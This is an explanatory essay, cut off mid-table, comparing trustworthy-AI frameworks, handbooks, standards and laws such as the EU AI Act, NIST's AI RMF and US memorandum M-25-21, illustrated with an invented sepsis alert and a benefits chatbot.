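# Trustworthy AI frameworks and handbooks, and their use in designing high-stakes systems

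## Kinds of framework, and what counts as high stakes

Trustworthy AI usually means AI systems that people have good reason to rely on. Since about 2016, governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers have published well over a hundred frameworks that set out what such a system needs. These include sets of principles, handbooks, checklists and standards. Most divide trustworthiness into components, such as safety, fairness and privacy. Frameworks matter most for high-stakes systems, meaning systems whose errors can seriously damage someone's life, health, liberty, livelihood or rights.

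The choice of an alarm threshold shows how the documents differ. A hospital is installing an alert for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly if untreated. The software scores each patient from vital signs and blood tests and sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis. A low threshold catches 45 of them and raises 200 false alarms, while a high one catches 35 and raises 60. The low threshold finds ten more patients but raises 140 more false alarms, or 14 for each extra patient, and nurses who hear too many false alarms start to ignore the true ones.

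A designer who consults a set of principles will read that AI should be safe and should benefit the people it affects. Both alarm thresholds she is considering meet those principles, so they don't help her choose. A handbook is more useful to her because it is written for people who build or buy systems. Using it, she will ask who answers the alarm, how many alarms that person can answer in a shift, which hospital records she can use to test both settings, and who approves the choice. A standard contains requirements that an auditor can check. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, the manufacturer must set criteria for acceptable risk, estimate the device's risks, compare them with the criteria and keep records, but it still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

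The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, adds legal duties and authorities to enforce them. If the Act classes the alert as "high-risk", the company that sells it must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Ferrario explains in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) that the company must also put the system through a conformity assessment before sale, monitor it afterwards, and assess it again after any "substantial modification". The designer still chooses the threshold in every case, but the documents differ in how much of her reasoning she has to write down and who can hold her to account for it.

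| Kind of document | Usual authors | Intended readers | Level of detail | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle set | Governments, international bodies, companies, expert groups | Policymakers, executives, the public | A short list of aims | No |
| Handbook or checklist | Public agencies, professional bodies, companies, researchers | Designers, buyers, project managers | Steps, questions, templates | No, unless an employer or a contract makes it so |
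| Standard | Standards bodies | Engineers, auditors | Requirements that an outsider can check | Voluntary, unless a law, regulator or contract calls for it |
| Law | Legislatures | Companies, public authorities, regulators, courts | Duties, mostly in general terms | Yes |

Some documents do not fit the table well. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is partly a set of principles and partly a handbook, and organisations adopt it voluntarily. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually cited by its number, M-25-21, Vought (2025) gave orders to US federal agencies as director of the White House budget office. The memorandum binds the agencies but creates no rights for the public.

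The frameworks multiplied quickly. The engineers' association IEEE published a first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016, and researchers who met at Asilomar in California agreed on 23 principles a month later. By 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had counted 84 documents of ethical principles or guidelines for AI. In the same year an expert group set up by the European Commission issued its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its own principles. Law and more detailed guidance came later, with the Commission proposing the AI Act in 2021 and NIST releasing its framework in 2023. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, amended it in May 2026. An executive order of 2026 also changed the vocabulary, directing US agencies to write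 "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), keeps the old statutory definition under the new name, so at least for NIH the term covers the same systems as before.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

Two parties usually share responsibility for a system. The provider develops it and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer uses it in its own work. With the sepsis alert, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a guide on a legal blog, says that deployers' typical duties under the AI Act include telling people that AI plays a part in decisions about them and assigning competent staff to oversee the system.

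The provider also specifies the system's intended purpose, meaning its use and the context and conditions of that use. Sales material counts as part of this specification, as does the manual. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company that sells a general-purpose system cannot rely on a line in its terms of service excluding high-risk uses if its advertising promotes them.

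This division of labour works less well once the deployer changes the product. Ferrario describes an AI system that sorts emergency patients into low and high priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints, while the hospital's own data engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. The provider insists that it is still the same system, but many of the clinicians disagree. Whether it is the same system has legal consequences for both the provider and the hospital. The European Commission reads the Act as giving a deployer a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A hospital that moves an alarm threshold within a range that the provider planned for and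 assessed would very probably remain a deployer. A hospital that reworks the model itself might take on a provider's obligations, possibly without realising it.

### Risk

The AI Act and NIST's framework both define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. For every 1,000 patients, the sepsis alert misses 5 and raises 200 false alarms at the low threshold, and misses 15 and raises 60 false alarms at the high threshold. A miss may be fatal, while a false alarm takes a few minutes and may lead to an unnecessary blood test. If the designer multiplies likelihood by severity, the low threshold carries less risk whenever one missed patient is more than 14 times as bad as one false alarm.

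The method is less reliable than the arithmetic makes it look, although few people would dispute that comparison. The two harms interact, because false alarms wear out the nurses, which causes misses. Many of the harms the frameworks cover, such as a wrongful refusal of asylum, also have no agreed unit of severity.

Risk is also hard to use for deciding which systems deserve special care, because that decision has to come before anyone has tested the system, when nobody knows how likely an error is. Rule-makers therefore need something they can observe in advance. The EU looks at the system's intended purpose, the US government looks at the part its output plays in a decision, and NIST leaves the organisation to judge how bad the consequences could be.

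### Three ways of drawing the line

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk: nine prohibited practices, high-risk systems, limited-risk systems, and everything else. A system can be high-risk by either of two routes. According to the Commission's summary, the product-safety route covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act. The product must also be of a type that an outside body has to assess before sale. A sepsis alert would normally qualify by this route, as a medical device.

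The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Working in one of these areas does not make a system high-risk. It has to have one of the specific uses that Annex III names, and the European Commission treats that list as exhaustive unless it formally amends it. Even then a provider can claim an exemption, which the Commission calls the filter, if the system only

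- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed,
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
- prepares the ground for an assessment.

The filter is never available for systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate someone's personal characteristics or circumstances. Providers classify their own systems, supervised by national authorities. These details come from a non-binding draft dated May 2026, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. The high-risk rules apply from December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2028 for products.

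In the United States, M-25-21 has a category of "high-impact AI" for the federal government's own systems. Vought defined it as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six interests: civil rights and privacy; access to things like housing, credit and employment; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure and public safety; and strategic assets. Fifteen groups of uses are presumed to be high-impact, and an agency that disagrees about a particular system has to give its reasons in writing. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, which had treated threats to safety and threats to rights as separate tiers, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. M-25-21 was still in force in August 2026.

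For a high-impact use, the agency must, among other things, test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency that does not comply has to stop using the AI, although small pilots are exempt and the agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so a sepsis alert that doctors treat as a principal basis for action is presumed to be high-impact in a federal veterans' hospital but is not covered in a private one.

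NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) has no category of this sort. An organisation that follows the framework ranks its own systems by the likelihood and severity of harm in their context of use, gives the riskiest the most thorough treatment, and stops work on any whose risks it finds unacceptable. The organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. The framework was under revision in August 2026, so this may change. In the American memorandum, Vought also told agencies to keep their precautions proportionate to the anticipated risk.

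### A chatbot that drafts benefit decisions

Suppose a public benefits office gives its clerks a chatbot that reads an application and drafts a reasoned decision for the clerk to edit and sign.

Under EU law this is fairly clearly a high-risk system. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate a person's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The clerk's signature does not change this, because in the European Commission's view human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The filter is unlikely to exempt the system either, because the Commission considers that a system producing a specific recommendation on a case plays a decisive role and so cannot be merely preparatory. In two similar examples from the Commission, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application is high-risk, even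 though the handler remains responsible for the decision, while a chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt. This system goes further than both because it drafts the whole decision. It probably also carries out profiling, since the draft assesses someone's economic situation. A vendor could not avoid the classification by splitting the product into a fact-finder, a legal adviser and a letter-writer, since the Commission would treat the linked parts as one system.

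The provider is less obvious. If the office took a general-purpose chatbot that was not high-risk and used it on benefit files, the office changed the chatbot's intended purpose and may have become the provider itself, with duties that few benefits offices are equipped to carry out.

In a US federal agency, whether the chatbot counts as high-impact depends on how the clerk uses its draft. Adjudicating requests for benefits is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so the agency would have to show that the draft is not a principal basis for the decision. The most detailed official reading of "principal basis" concerns recruitment and applies to benefits only by analogy. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), writing as director of the Office of Personnel Management, advised agencies that AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official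 independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. He called the test "functional, not formal", so a use is high-impact if officials in practice just ratify the software's output, whatever the written procedure is. On this reasoning, the same chatbot is high-impact in an office where clerks sign forty drafts an hour, but not in one where they open each file and work out the entitlement themselves.

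That seems right about what matters, but it is hard to apply. The agency has to classify the chatbot before the clerks have used it, when it has good reason to expect that they will read carefully. Testing and monitoring might show otherwise, but they are compulsory only if the agency has already classified the use as high-impact. Kupor partly addresses this in hiring by asking for sampling and quality checks on AI that screens applicants. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, still objected that agencies often treat a tool as low-impact because it does not itself make the decision, even when it has a large effect on the outcome.

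The EU's approach is firmer but does not entirely avoid the problem. The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If the handler reads only the summary, a missing diagnosis can decide a claim as surely as a recommendation can. So for summaries, at least, the European exemption rests on the same assumption about human behaviour as the American one.

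An office that followed NIST's approach would start from the severity of the harm. A wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay its rent, so the chatbot should be near the top of the office's priorities, whatever the clerk does with the draft. But an office in a hurry could rate the harm as minor, and nothing in a voluntary framework would prevent that.

The absence of a list has one advantage. A tax office might use the same chatbot to draft decisions on whether to remit a poor household's tax debt. The European Commission excludes tax remission from this entry in Annex III because it does not consider remission a benefit or service as such. But the household may stand to lose the same amount of money, so an organisation that ranks its systems by severity would have no reason to treat the two uses differently.

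## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work, and it does not require a good opinion of the thing. A clerk who signs a benefits chatbot's drafts without opening the case files is relying on the chatbot. She may do so despite doubts about it, because she has forty drafts to sign in the next hour.

Trust is an attitude, and many philosophers think it involves more than expecting a good result. They often distinguish it from reliance as Annette Baier did in her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", where she argued that people we trust can betray us, while people we only rely on can just disappoint us. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. Women who know his reasons can rely on him while the sanctions last, but he cannot betray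 their trust because they do not trust him.

Trustworthiness is the property of a person or system that makes trust in it well placed. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has pointed out that trust and trustworthiness often don't coincide, since deceivers win trust and trustworthy people sometimes fail to. The same happens with software. Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert raised so many false alarms that the nurses learned to silence it. When the hospital replaces it with a much better one, the nurses silence that too for months. Conversely, a benefits office might use a chatbot that writes such fluent and courteous refusals that clerks and applicants accept them all, although one in five is wrong.

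People can reasonably distrust a sound system. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, mention an algorithm that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods in the Netherlands, one of several public systems that drew wide criticism and closed. A family from such a neighbourhood has good reason to distrust the next system, even a sound one, because they cannot tell from outside whether it is sound. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, regard such distrust as a legitimate response to injustice and object to treating it as a fault in the public that designers should correct.

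### Two definitions

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The definition covers information technology in general, and its notes extend it to services, data and organisations. Verification includes measurement and demonstration with objective evidence. The characteristics that need verifying depend on the context, and the notes list fifteen examples, including accuracy, safety, privacy and usability, but not fairness.

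The EU expert group instead defined trustworthy AI in its 2019 guidelines as lawful, ethical and robust both technically and socially, and divided this definition into seven requirements.

The ISO/IEC definition works well when stakeholders expect a lot and agree with each other. If they expect little, a poor system can qualify as trustworthy. A vendor that promises 60% accuracy and delivers it has verifiably met its customers' expectations. An applicant whom the benefits office has treated badly for years may expect nothing better from its chatbot.

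The definition is harder still to apply when expectations conflict, because it contains no rule for deciding between them. Suppose patients expect the sepsis alert to catch nine cases in ten, and the ward manager expects no more than 100 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The low threshold meets only the patients' expectation, and the high one meets only the manager's. Requiring verification may also favour expectations that are easier to check, such as a limit on false alarms, over a patient's expectation that staff will take her seriously.

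Popular expectations can also conflict with legal principle. In a study that Laux and colleagues review, Kennedy and others found that people minded more when software wrongly predicted that someone would not reoffend than when it wrongly predicted that they would. Many criminal justice systems follow the opposite principle, that it is better to let a guilty person go than to punish an innocent one.

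The expert group's definition does not depend on anyone's expectations, so a system that discriminates unlawfully fails it even if its users are content. But somebody still has to judge what is ethical. The group accepted that principles can conflict, and it advised developers to abandon a design if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, since rights such as human dignity cannot be balanced against other interests. It left everything else to the developer's judgement. Laux and colleagues report that, under the group's assessment list, developers consider whether the system makes "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". Neither alarm threshold plainly violates human dignity, so the designer of the sepsis alert must still decide how many missed patients are too many.

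She can do more by using the definitions together. Law and basic rights set minimum requirements that apply even when people expect less. Beyond those requirements, she can write down what each group expects, as a number where possible. When expectations conflict, she can record whose was set aside and who made that decision.

### The category objection

Some writers, including Ryan, think both definitions involve a category mistake, because software is not the sort of thing that can be trustworthy.

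1. Trusting someone means more than predicting what they will do. It means counting on their goodwill, or on their honouring an obligation for which others can hold them responsible.
2. We can therefore trust only something that is capable of goodwill or responsibility.
3. Something that we cannot trust cannot be worthy of trust.
4. Software feels nothing for the people who depend on it, and nobody can sensibly blame it.
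5. So software can be reliable but not trustworthy. Only people, and perhaps organisations, can be trustworthy.

The argument depends mainly on Premise 1. Ryan grants that people can have confidence in software, that software can be competent, and that people are vulnerable when it fails. What he calls the rational account of trust requires nothing more. He rejects that account because it implies that the women trust their sexist employer. It also fits badly with O'Neill's observation that people sometimes place trust in someone with an indifferent record, as when they sign a peace treaty with a former enemy.

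Ryan argues that software cannot betray anyone, using Herman Tavani's story about a robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot, that refuses to drive through a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down but admits it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot's programming left it no choice. Ryan limited his argument to "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, and many systems now in use are much more general. His argument probably still applies to them, because being able to do more things does not by itself give a system goodwill or make it responsible.

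The computer scientist Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She takes trust to be a relationship between peers, and she does not count software as a peer. She adds that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that people can check how it performs and hold its makers to account. For example, she wrote that after every fatal driverless car crash up to that time, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted. She wants all developers to log who wrote which code and why, to document their tests, and to be liable for damage unless they can prove that they took due care.

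This would remove less trust than it seems to, because a patient cannot read the logs of a sepsis alert and has to trust the people who do. Bryson might well agree, since she ends by calling for more trustworthy institutions.

Both writers worry that if people trust the software rather than its makers, the makers can blame it when things go wrong. Bryson warns that an AI system with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company".

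#### Replies

*Trustworthy AI*, a response to critics in this debate, appeals to ordinary speech. People say they trust their own car, which is nearly new and well maintained, and distrust the neighbour's, which has not passed a safety test in years. The paper points out that anyone who ties trust to betrayal has to explain why these people are mistaken. A fairly simple explanation, given in *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, is that talk of trusting a tool is a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it.

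Other critics reject premise 1. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* objects that Ryan applies expectations from relations between people to software without showing that they belong there. *Beyond the algorithm* summarises an account by the philosophers Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They derive a system's obligations from its functions, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a record of doing successfully. On this view, goodwill can increase trustworthiness but is not necessary for it.

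In a related account from 2021, Jacovi and colleagues treated trust in AI as reliance on a stated contract. Ferrario traces the idea to the philosopher Katherine Hawley, for whom trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. A contract here is a document that sets out what the system will do and how well. The sepsis alert's contract might be to catch at least 90% of cases on adult wards with no more than 200 false alarms per 1,000 patients. Nurses can then trust the alert to do that much. If someone installs it on a children's ward and it fails there, the failure does not breach the contract, which covers only adult wards.

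A contract gives testers something definite to test, unlike talk of goodwill. But the company made the commitment, not the software, and if the alert catches only 70% of cases, the company will have to explain why. An undemanding contract is also easy to keep, so the problem of low expectations applies here too.

Another reply is that people really trust the organisation behind the system, which Ryan accepts. He writes that eBay users rely on the website and trust the company. Philosophers disagree about whether trusting a company means trusting the company itself or the people who work there, but his argument is compatible with either view. Jeff Buechner and Tavani went further and included software among the things people trust in a network of humans and machines. They compared this with a passenger who resents an airline for poor service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan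 thinks the comparison counts against them, because the passenger trusts the airline as a whole and there is no reason to single out its software.

Premise 4 may not hold forever. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what would allow software agents themselves to take part in accountability. Drawing on research about human institutions, they describe a process in which a party gives an account of its conduct, answers questions about it, and then receives a judgement and perhaps a sanction. Software that keeps good records could plausibly give the account and answer the questions, but sanctions are harder. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks for which someone can penalise it. But Bryson argues that legal deterrence works because people suffer when they lose liberty, property or status, and that nobody can build software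 that it would deter in the same way. A chatbot also can't compensate a family for a wrongly refused benefit unless somebody else supplies the money.

The objection seems right about responsibility but less convincing about vocabulary. Standards writers already apply "trustworthy" to services and data, and calling a system trustworthy does little harm if readers take it to mean that the system meets demanding, documented commitments and comes from an organisation that answers for them. The harm comes when people forget the organisation, as when a benefits office tells a family only that the system made the mistake.

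### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission, in drafting the AI Act, conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk, so that a system would in effect count as trustworthy once experts had accepted its risks. In a 2020 White Paper, the Commission named lack of trust as a main obstacle to the spread of AI. A year later, in its proposal for the Act, it proposed to ban systems whose risks it considered unacceptable and to require providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. An assessment before sale would ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

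Laux and colleagues see several problems with this. Acceptability is a value judgement, and the proposal left it mostly to developers. Developers want to sell the system, and they could often choose whether to involve an outside assessor. If they did, they paid the assessor's fee and could apparently choose the assessor. Trustworthiness also has to be maintained through repeated checks and public accountability, so nobody can settle it once before a sale. A label can also change how much people trust a system without improving the system.

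Much of the complaint about who decides still applies to the Act as adopted in 2024. Article 9(5) requires that a high-risk system's remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the sentence does not specify who makes that judgement (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, finds no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion on privacy. He reads the Act as leaving these choices to developers when they design the system, while standards bodies and regulators work out measures and acceptable levels over time. Until they do, a provider may have no official figure to check its own judgement against.

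"Conflation" overstates how closely the final Act ties trustworthiness to acceptable risk. The opening recitals of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which explain the law's purpose, present trustworthy AI as an aim alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Under these recitals, the rules should also take account of the expert group's guidelines. Providers of high-risk systems must keep risk acceptable, but Teichmann also lists duties on data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, which partly provides the repeated checking that Laux and colleagues want.

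*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more charitable reading, in which the Act uses risk as a proxy for trustworthiness without confusing the two. A patient cannot inspect a sepsis alert, but she can learn from its CE mark that it has been through a certification process that regulators oversee. But the proxy is only as good as the judgement behind it, because the mark looks the same if the provider accepted too much risk and no regulator noticed.

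It is also unclear whether the Act will make Europeans trust AI more. Laux and colleagues searched for research on public trust in government AI and found 541 papers, of which nine empirical studies met all their criteria. None of the empirical studies they examined had participants from the EU. *Beyond trustworthy AI* notes that the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust, although its recitals mention a need to build it. That omission may be sensible, because legislators cannot make the public trust companies, even if they can make those companies meet a standard.

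### Calibrated trust

In a 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers of automation should aim for appropriate reliance rather than simply more trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much use it where it fails, and people who trust it too little ignore it where it would help. Lee and See also considered how precisely trust follows differences in performance, which they called resolution.

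An invented example shows why resolution matters. Suppose the benefits chatbot drafts 1,000 decisions, and gets 95% right for 800 simple claims but only 70% right for 200 claims from people with irregular incomes. That makes 40 errors in the first group and 60 in the second, so 90% of the drafts are right. A clerk who assumes every draft has a 90% chance of being right is correct on average, but she trusts the drafts for simple claims too little and the others too much. If she has time to check 200 drafts, she will find about 20 of the 100 errors by picking at random, but she can find 60 if she knows where the chatbot is weak and checks the claims with irregular incomes.

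For this she needs the error rate for each kind of claim, and a statement that the chatbot is trustworthy would not help her. In the model that Lee and See used, performance is only one basis for trust. As Laux and colleagues summarise it, people also consider how a system works and what its designers intended. An applicant might reasonably care whether the office bought the chatbot to pay claims faster or to refuse more of them. Experiments on overreliance, which belong under human oversight, would need to test whether clerks adjust their checking when they have such information.

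Designers who aim to raise trust may make different choices from those who aim to deserve it. In one experiment that Laux and colleagues review, Aoki asked people in Japan about care plans prepared with AI. More of them preferred such a plan to one made without AI when they were assured that a human was still involved in the decision. Since the assurance alone had this effect, an office could raise trust without deserving it by having a clerk sign every plan unread.

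Honesty sometimes reduces trust. When the UK government tried to be more open by sending Parliament detailed annual reports on animal experiments, public mistrust of scientists and drug companies seems to have grown. People may also stop trusting a largely reliable system after seeing it make a mistake. A company has to publish its error rates to deserve trust, but doing so may make people trust it less, and some customers may leave. Companies that want to be trusted therefore have a reason to withhold their error rates.

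A lack of complaints does not show that trust is well placed. Laux and colleagues cite research by Bigman and others in which discrimination by an algorithm provoked less outrage than discrimination by a person. A benefits office that switched from clerks to a chatbot might receive fewer protests about the same unfair refusals.

Amugongo and colleagues doubt that compliance with a standard can create trust. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others, and describe trust as a relationship that grows through long collaboration between developers and a community. For the benefits office, that would mean working with applicants' families starting at the design stage, when their expectations can still affect what the chatbot does.

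## What the main frameworks and handbooks cover

A framework that divides trustworthiness into components gives designers and auditors narrower questions to work on, such as whether a system is secure or whether people can challenge its results. The published lists of components overlap a good deal, but they define the components differently, so two companies can both report on "transparency" or "robustness" after doing quite different work.

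### Four lists of components

The EU's expert group had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. It began its 2019 guidelines with four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means being open about a system's purpose and able to explain its decisions. The group derived seven requirements from these principles and added a trial checklist for developers. Its definition of trustworthy AI includes lawfulness, but the guidelines cover only ethics and robustness because the group assumed compliance with the law.

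The OECD's member governments and several others adopted five principles for AI in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. Each principle is about a paragraph long. The principles come with five recommendations for national policy, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It also lists 72 more specific outcomes that organisations can choose from, grouped under the headings govern, map, measure and manage.

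ISO/IEC TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), is a technical report, which surveys a field without setting requirements, so no product can be certified against it. It discusses transparency, explainability and controllability as ways to establish trust, and describes how to assess and achieve seven properties, including reliability, safety and privacy.

The table groups the four lists by subject. "Within" marks a subject that the authors treated as part of a broader component.

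| Subject | EU expert group | OECD | NIST | ISO/IEC TR 24028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the system works | Within technical robustness and safety | Within robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable | Accuracy, reliability |
| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Safe | Safety |
| Attacks and breakdowns | Within technical robustness and safety | Within robustness, security and safety | Secure and resilient | Security, resilience, availability |
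| Openness and explanation | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency, explainability |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Within rule of law, human rights and democratic values | None; covered in the 72 outcomes | Controllability |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Within rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy |
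| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Within rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Fair, with harmful bias managed | None; covers bias as a weakness to reduce |
| Answering for results | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | None |
| Society and the environment | Societal and environmental wellbeing | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and wellbeing | None; environmental impact is one of the 72 outcomes | None |

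Suppose the benefits chatbot drafts a refusal, the clerk signs it, and the family wants to challenge it. The EU expert group covers such challenges under accountability, which includes redress. The OECD covers them under transparency and explainability, since people need information before they can contest a result. NIST's framework covers them under measurement, where one outcome includes ways for people to "report problems and appeal system outcomes".

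Faults in data can also fall under different headings, depending on the framework. If a hospital recorded many sepsis diagnoses hours late, a model trained on those records might raise its alarm late too. The EU group put data quality under privacy and data governance, whereas a team using NIST's list would be more likely to find the fault when testing for validity. Many organisations give privacy to their lawyers and validity to their engineers. The choice of framework there could affect who looks for the late diagnoses, and the lawyers are less likely to find them.

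"Robustness" is probably the term whose meaning varies most between frameworks. The EU group uses it to cover resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy and reproducible results. NIST uses it for a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances, treats it as contributing to validity, and covers attacks mainly under security. A vendor that calls its sepsis alert robust may therefore mean that it withstood attacks or that it worked in a second hospital, and a buyer can find out which by asking what tests the vendor ran.

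#### What the lists leave out

NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI don't include human oversight. The framework covers it elsewhere, in outcomes on defining people's roles and documenting how they will supervise the system. But many organisations will see the seven characteristics on a slide or as headings in a procurement form. A benefits office that worked only from those could approve a chatbot without deciding how clerks should check its drafts.

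The same NIST framework includes environmental impact in its measurement outcomes, although NIST does not count it among the seven characteristics of trustworthiness. The outcomes include at least one for each characteristic, followed by one for the environmental effects of training and managing models. An organisation that follows them all would therefore assess environmental impact alongside fairness and privacy.

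Most of the properties TR 24028 sets out to cover belong to traditional engineering. A chatbot could score well on all of them and still refuse valid claims from one ethnic group more often than from another, if that group is too small to affect overall accuracy much. The report's discussion of bias might alert a careful reader to this problem, but a reader who used only the list of properties would miss it.

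None of the four lists includes whether an organisation should use AI for the task at all. The EU group came closest by recommending assessing effects on fundamental rights before development. NIST addresses the question outside its list of characteristics, in outcomes that include deciding whether to proceed and considering "viable non-AI alternative systems". For the benefits office, the alternative might be hiring two more clerks or using a shorter form.

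The people who produce the training data also get little attention. Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 sets of guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) and found that few covered the labour of people who label data and moderate content. A system can meet every component in the table even if its provider paid those people badly.

The lists contain no numerical pass marks. NIST leaves the choice of measures and their "precise threshold values" to human judgement, and TR 24028 excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. This is reasonable for documents that cover every sector, because an error rate that is tolerable in a film recommender would be dangerous in a sepsis alert. However, two organisations can follow the same list and accept very different systems.

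### How NIST arranges its seven characteristics

In NIST's diagram, validity and reliability form a base under the other characteristics, and the framework describes them as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A benefits chatbot that gets half of its decisions wrong is not fit to use, even if it has excellent encryption, complete logs and a clear explanation for every draft. Yet Raji and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that AI policy debates often take it for granted that the products work.

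A system can meet its validity requirement and still have a serious problem. The chatbot in the earlier example gets 90% of drafts right overall, but only 70% for people with irregular incomes. Its validity depends on what the office required, and it would pass a requirement of 85% accuracy across all claims. NIST says accuracy measurements "may include" separate results for different segments of the data, so the tester decides whether to include them. An office that treats validity as settled before it looks at fairness could easily miss the lower accuracy for people with irregular incomes, or discover it only after signing the contract.

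NIST's diagram shows accountability and transparency as a vertical bar beside the other characteristics because they relate to all of them. An outsider who cannot see how a company tested its alert has trouble judging whether it is secure, private or fair. NIST adds that a transparent system may have none of these qualities. Transparency lets a hospital find out that an alert is poor before buying it.

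NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". If an auditor gives a system nine out of ten for six characteristics and two for privacy, the average is eight, but in NIST's view the privacy score matters more. A company that leaks patients' records should not be able to make up for it by explaining its predictions well.

Taken literally, the remark implies that a trade-off improves a system if it raises the lowest score. Suppose engineers protect patients' identities by blurring the training data, which raises the privacy score from 4 to 7 and lowers the validity score from 9 to 6. The total stays at 13, but the lowest score rises from 4 to 6, so the system has improved. If they blur the data further, so that privacy rises to 9 and validity falls to 4, the lowest score returns to 4 and the improvement is lost.

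NIST probably did not intend a formula. Privacy and accuracy have no common scale, and NIST cautions that the characteristics rarely all apply and that their importance varies with the setting. If an alert that predicts faults in a power station's pumps uses no personal data, poor privacy protection is no reason to distrust it. Someone has to decide which characteristics matter for a given use before judging a system by its weakest one. Under the framework, measurement can reveal a trade-off, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake, and the reasons should be open and justifiable.

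The EU expert group, by contrast, treated its seven requirements as equally important and made none the foundation for the others. This gives designers less guidance on where to start, but makes it harder for a company to treat fairness as something to add once the product works.

### What 84 documents agree on

The best-known evidence of agreement among frameworks comes from *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Jobin, Ienca and Vayena coded the text of the 84 documents they had found and grouped the codes into eleven themes. Five themes appeared in more than half of the documents, but none appeared in all 84.

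| Theme | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms they grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, disclosure, communication |
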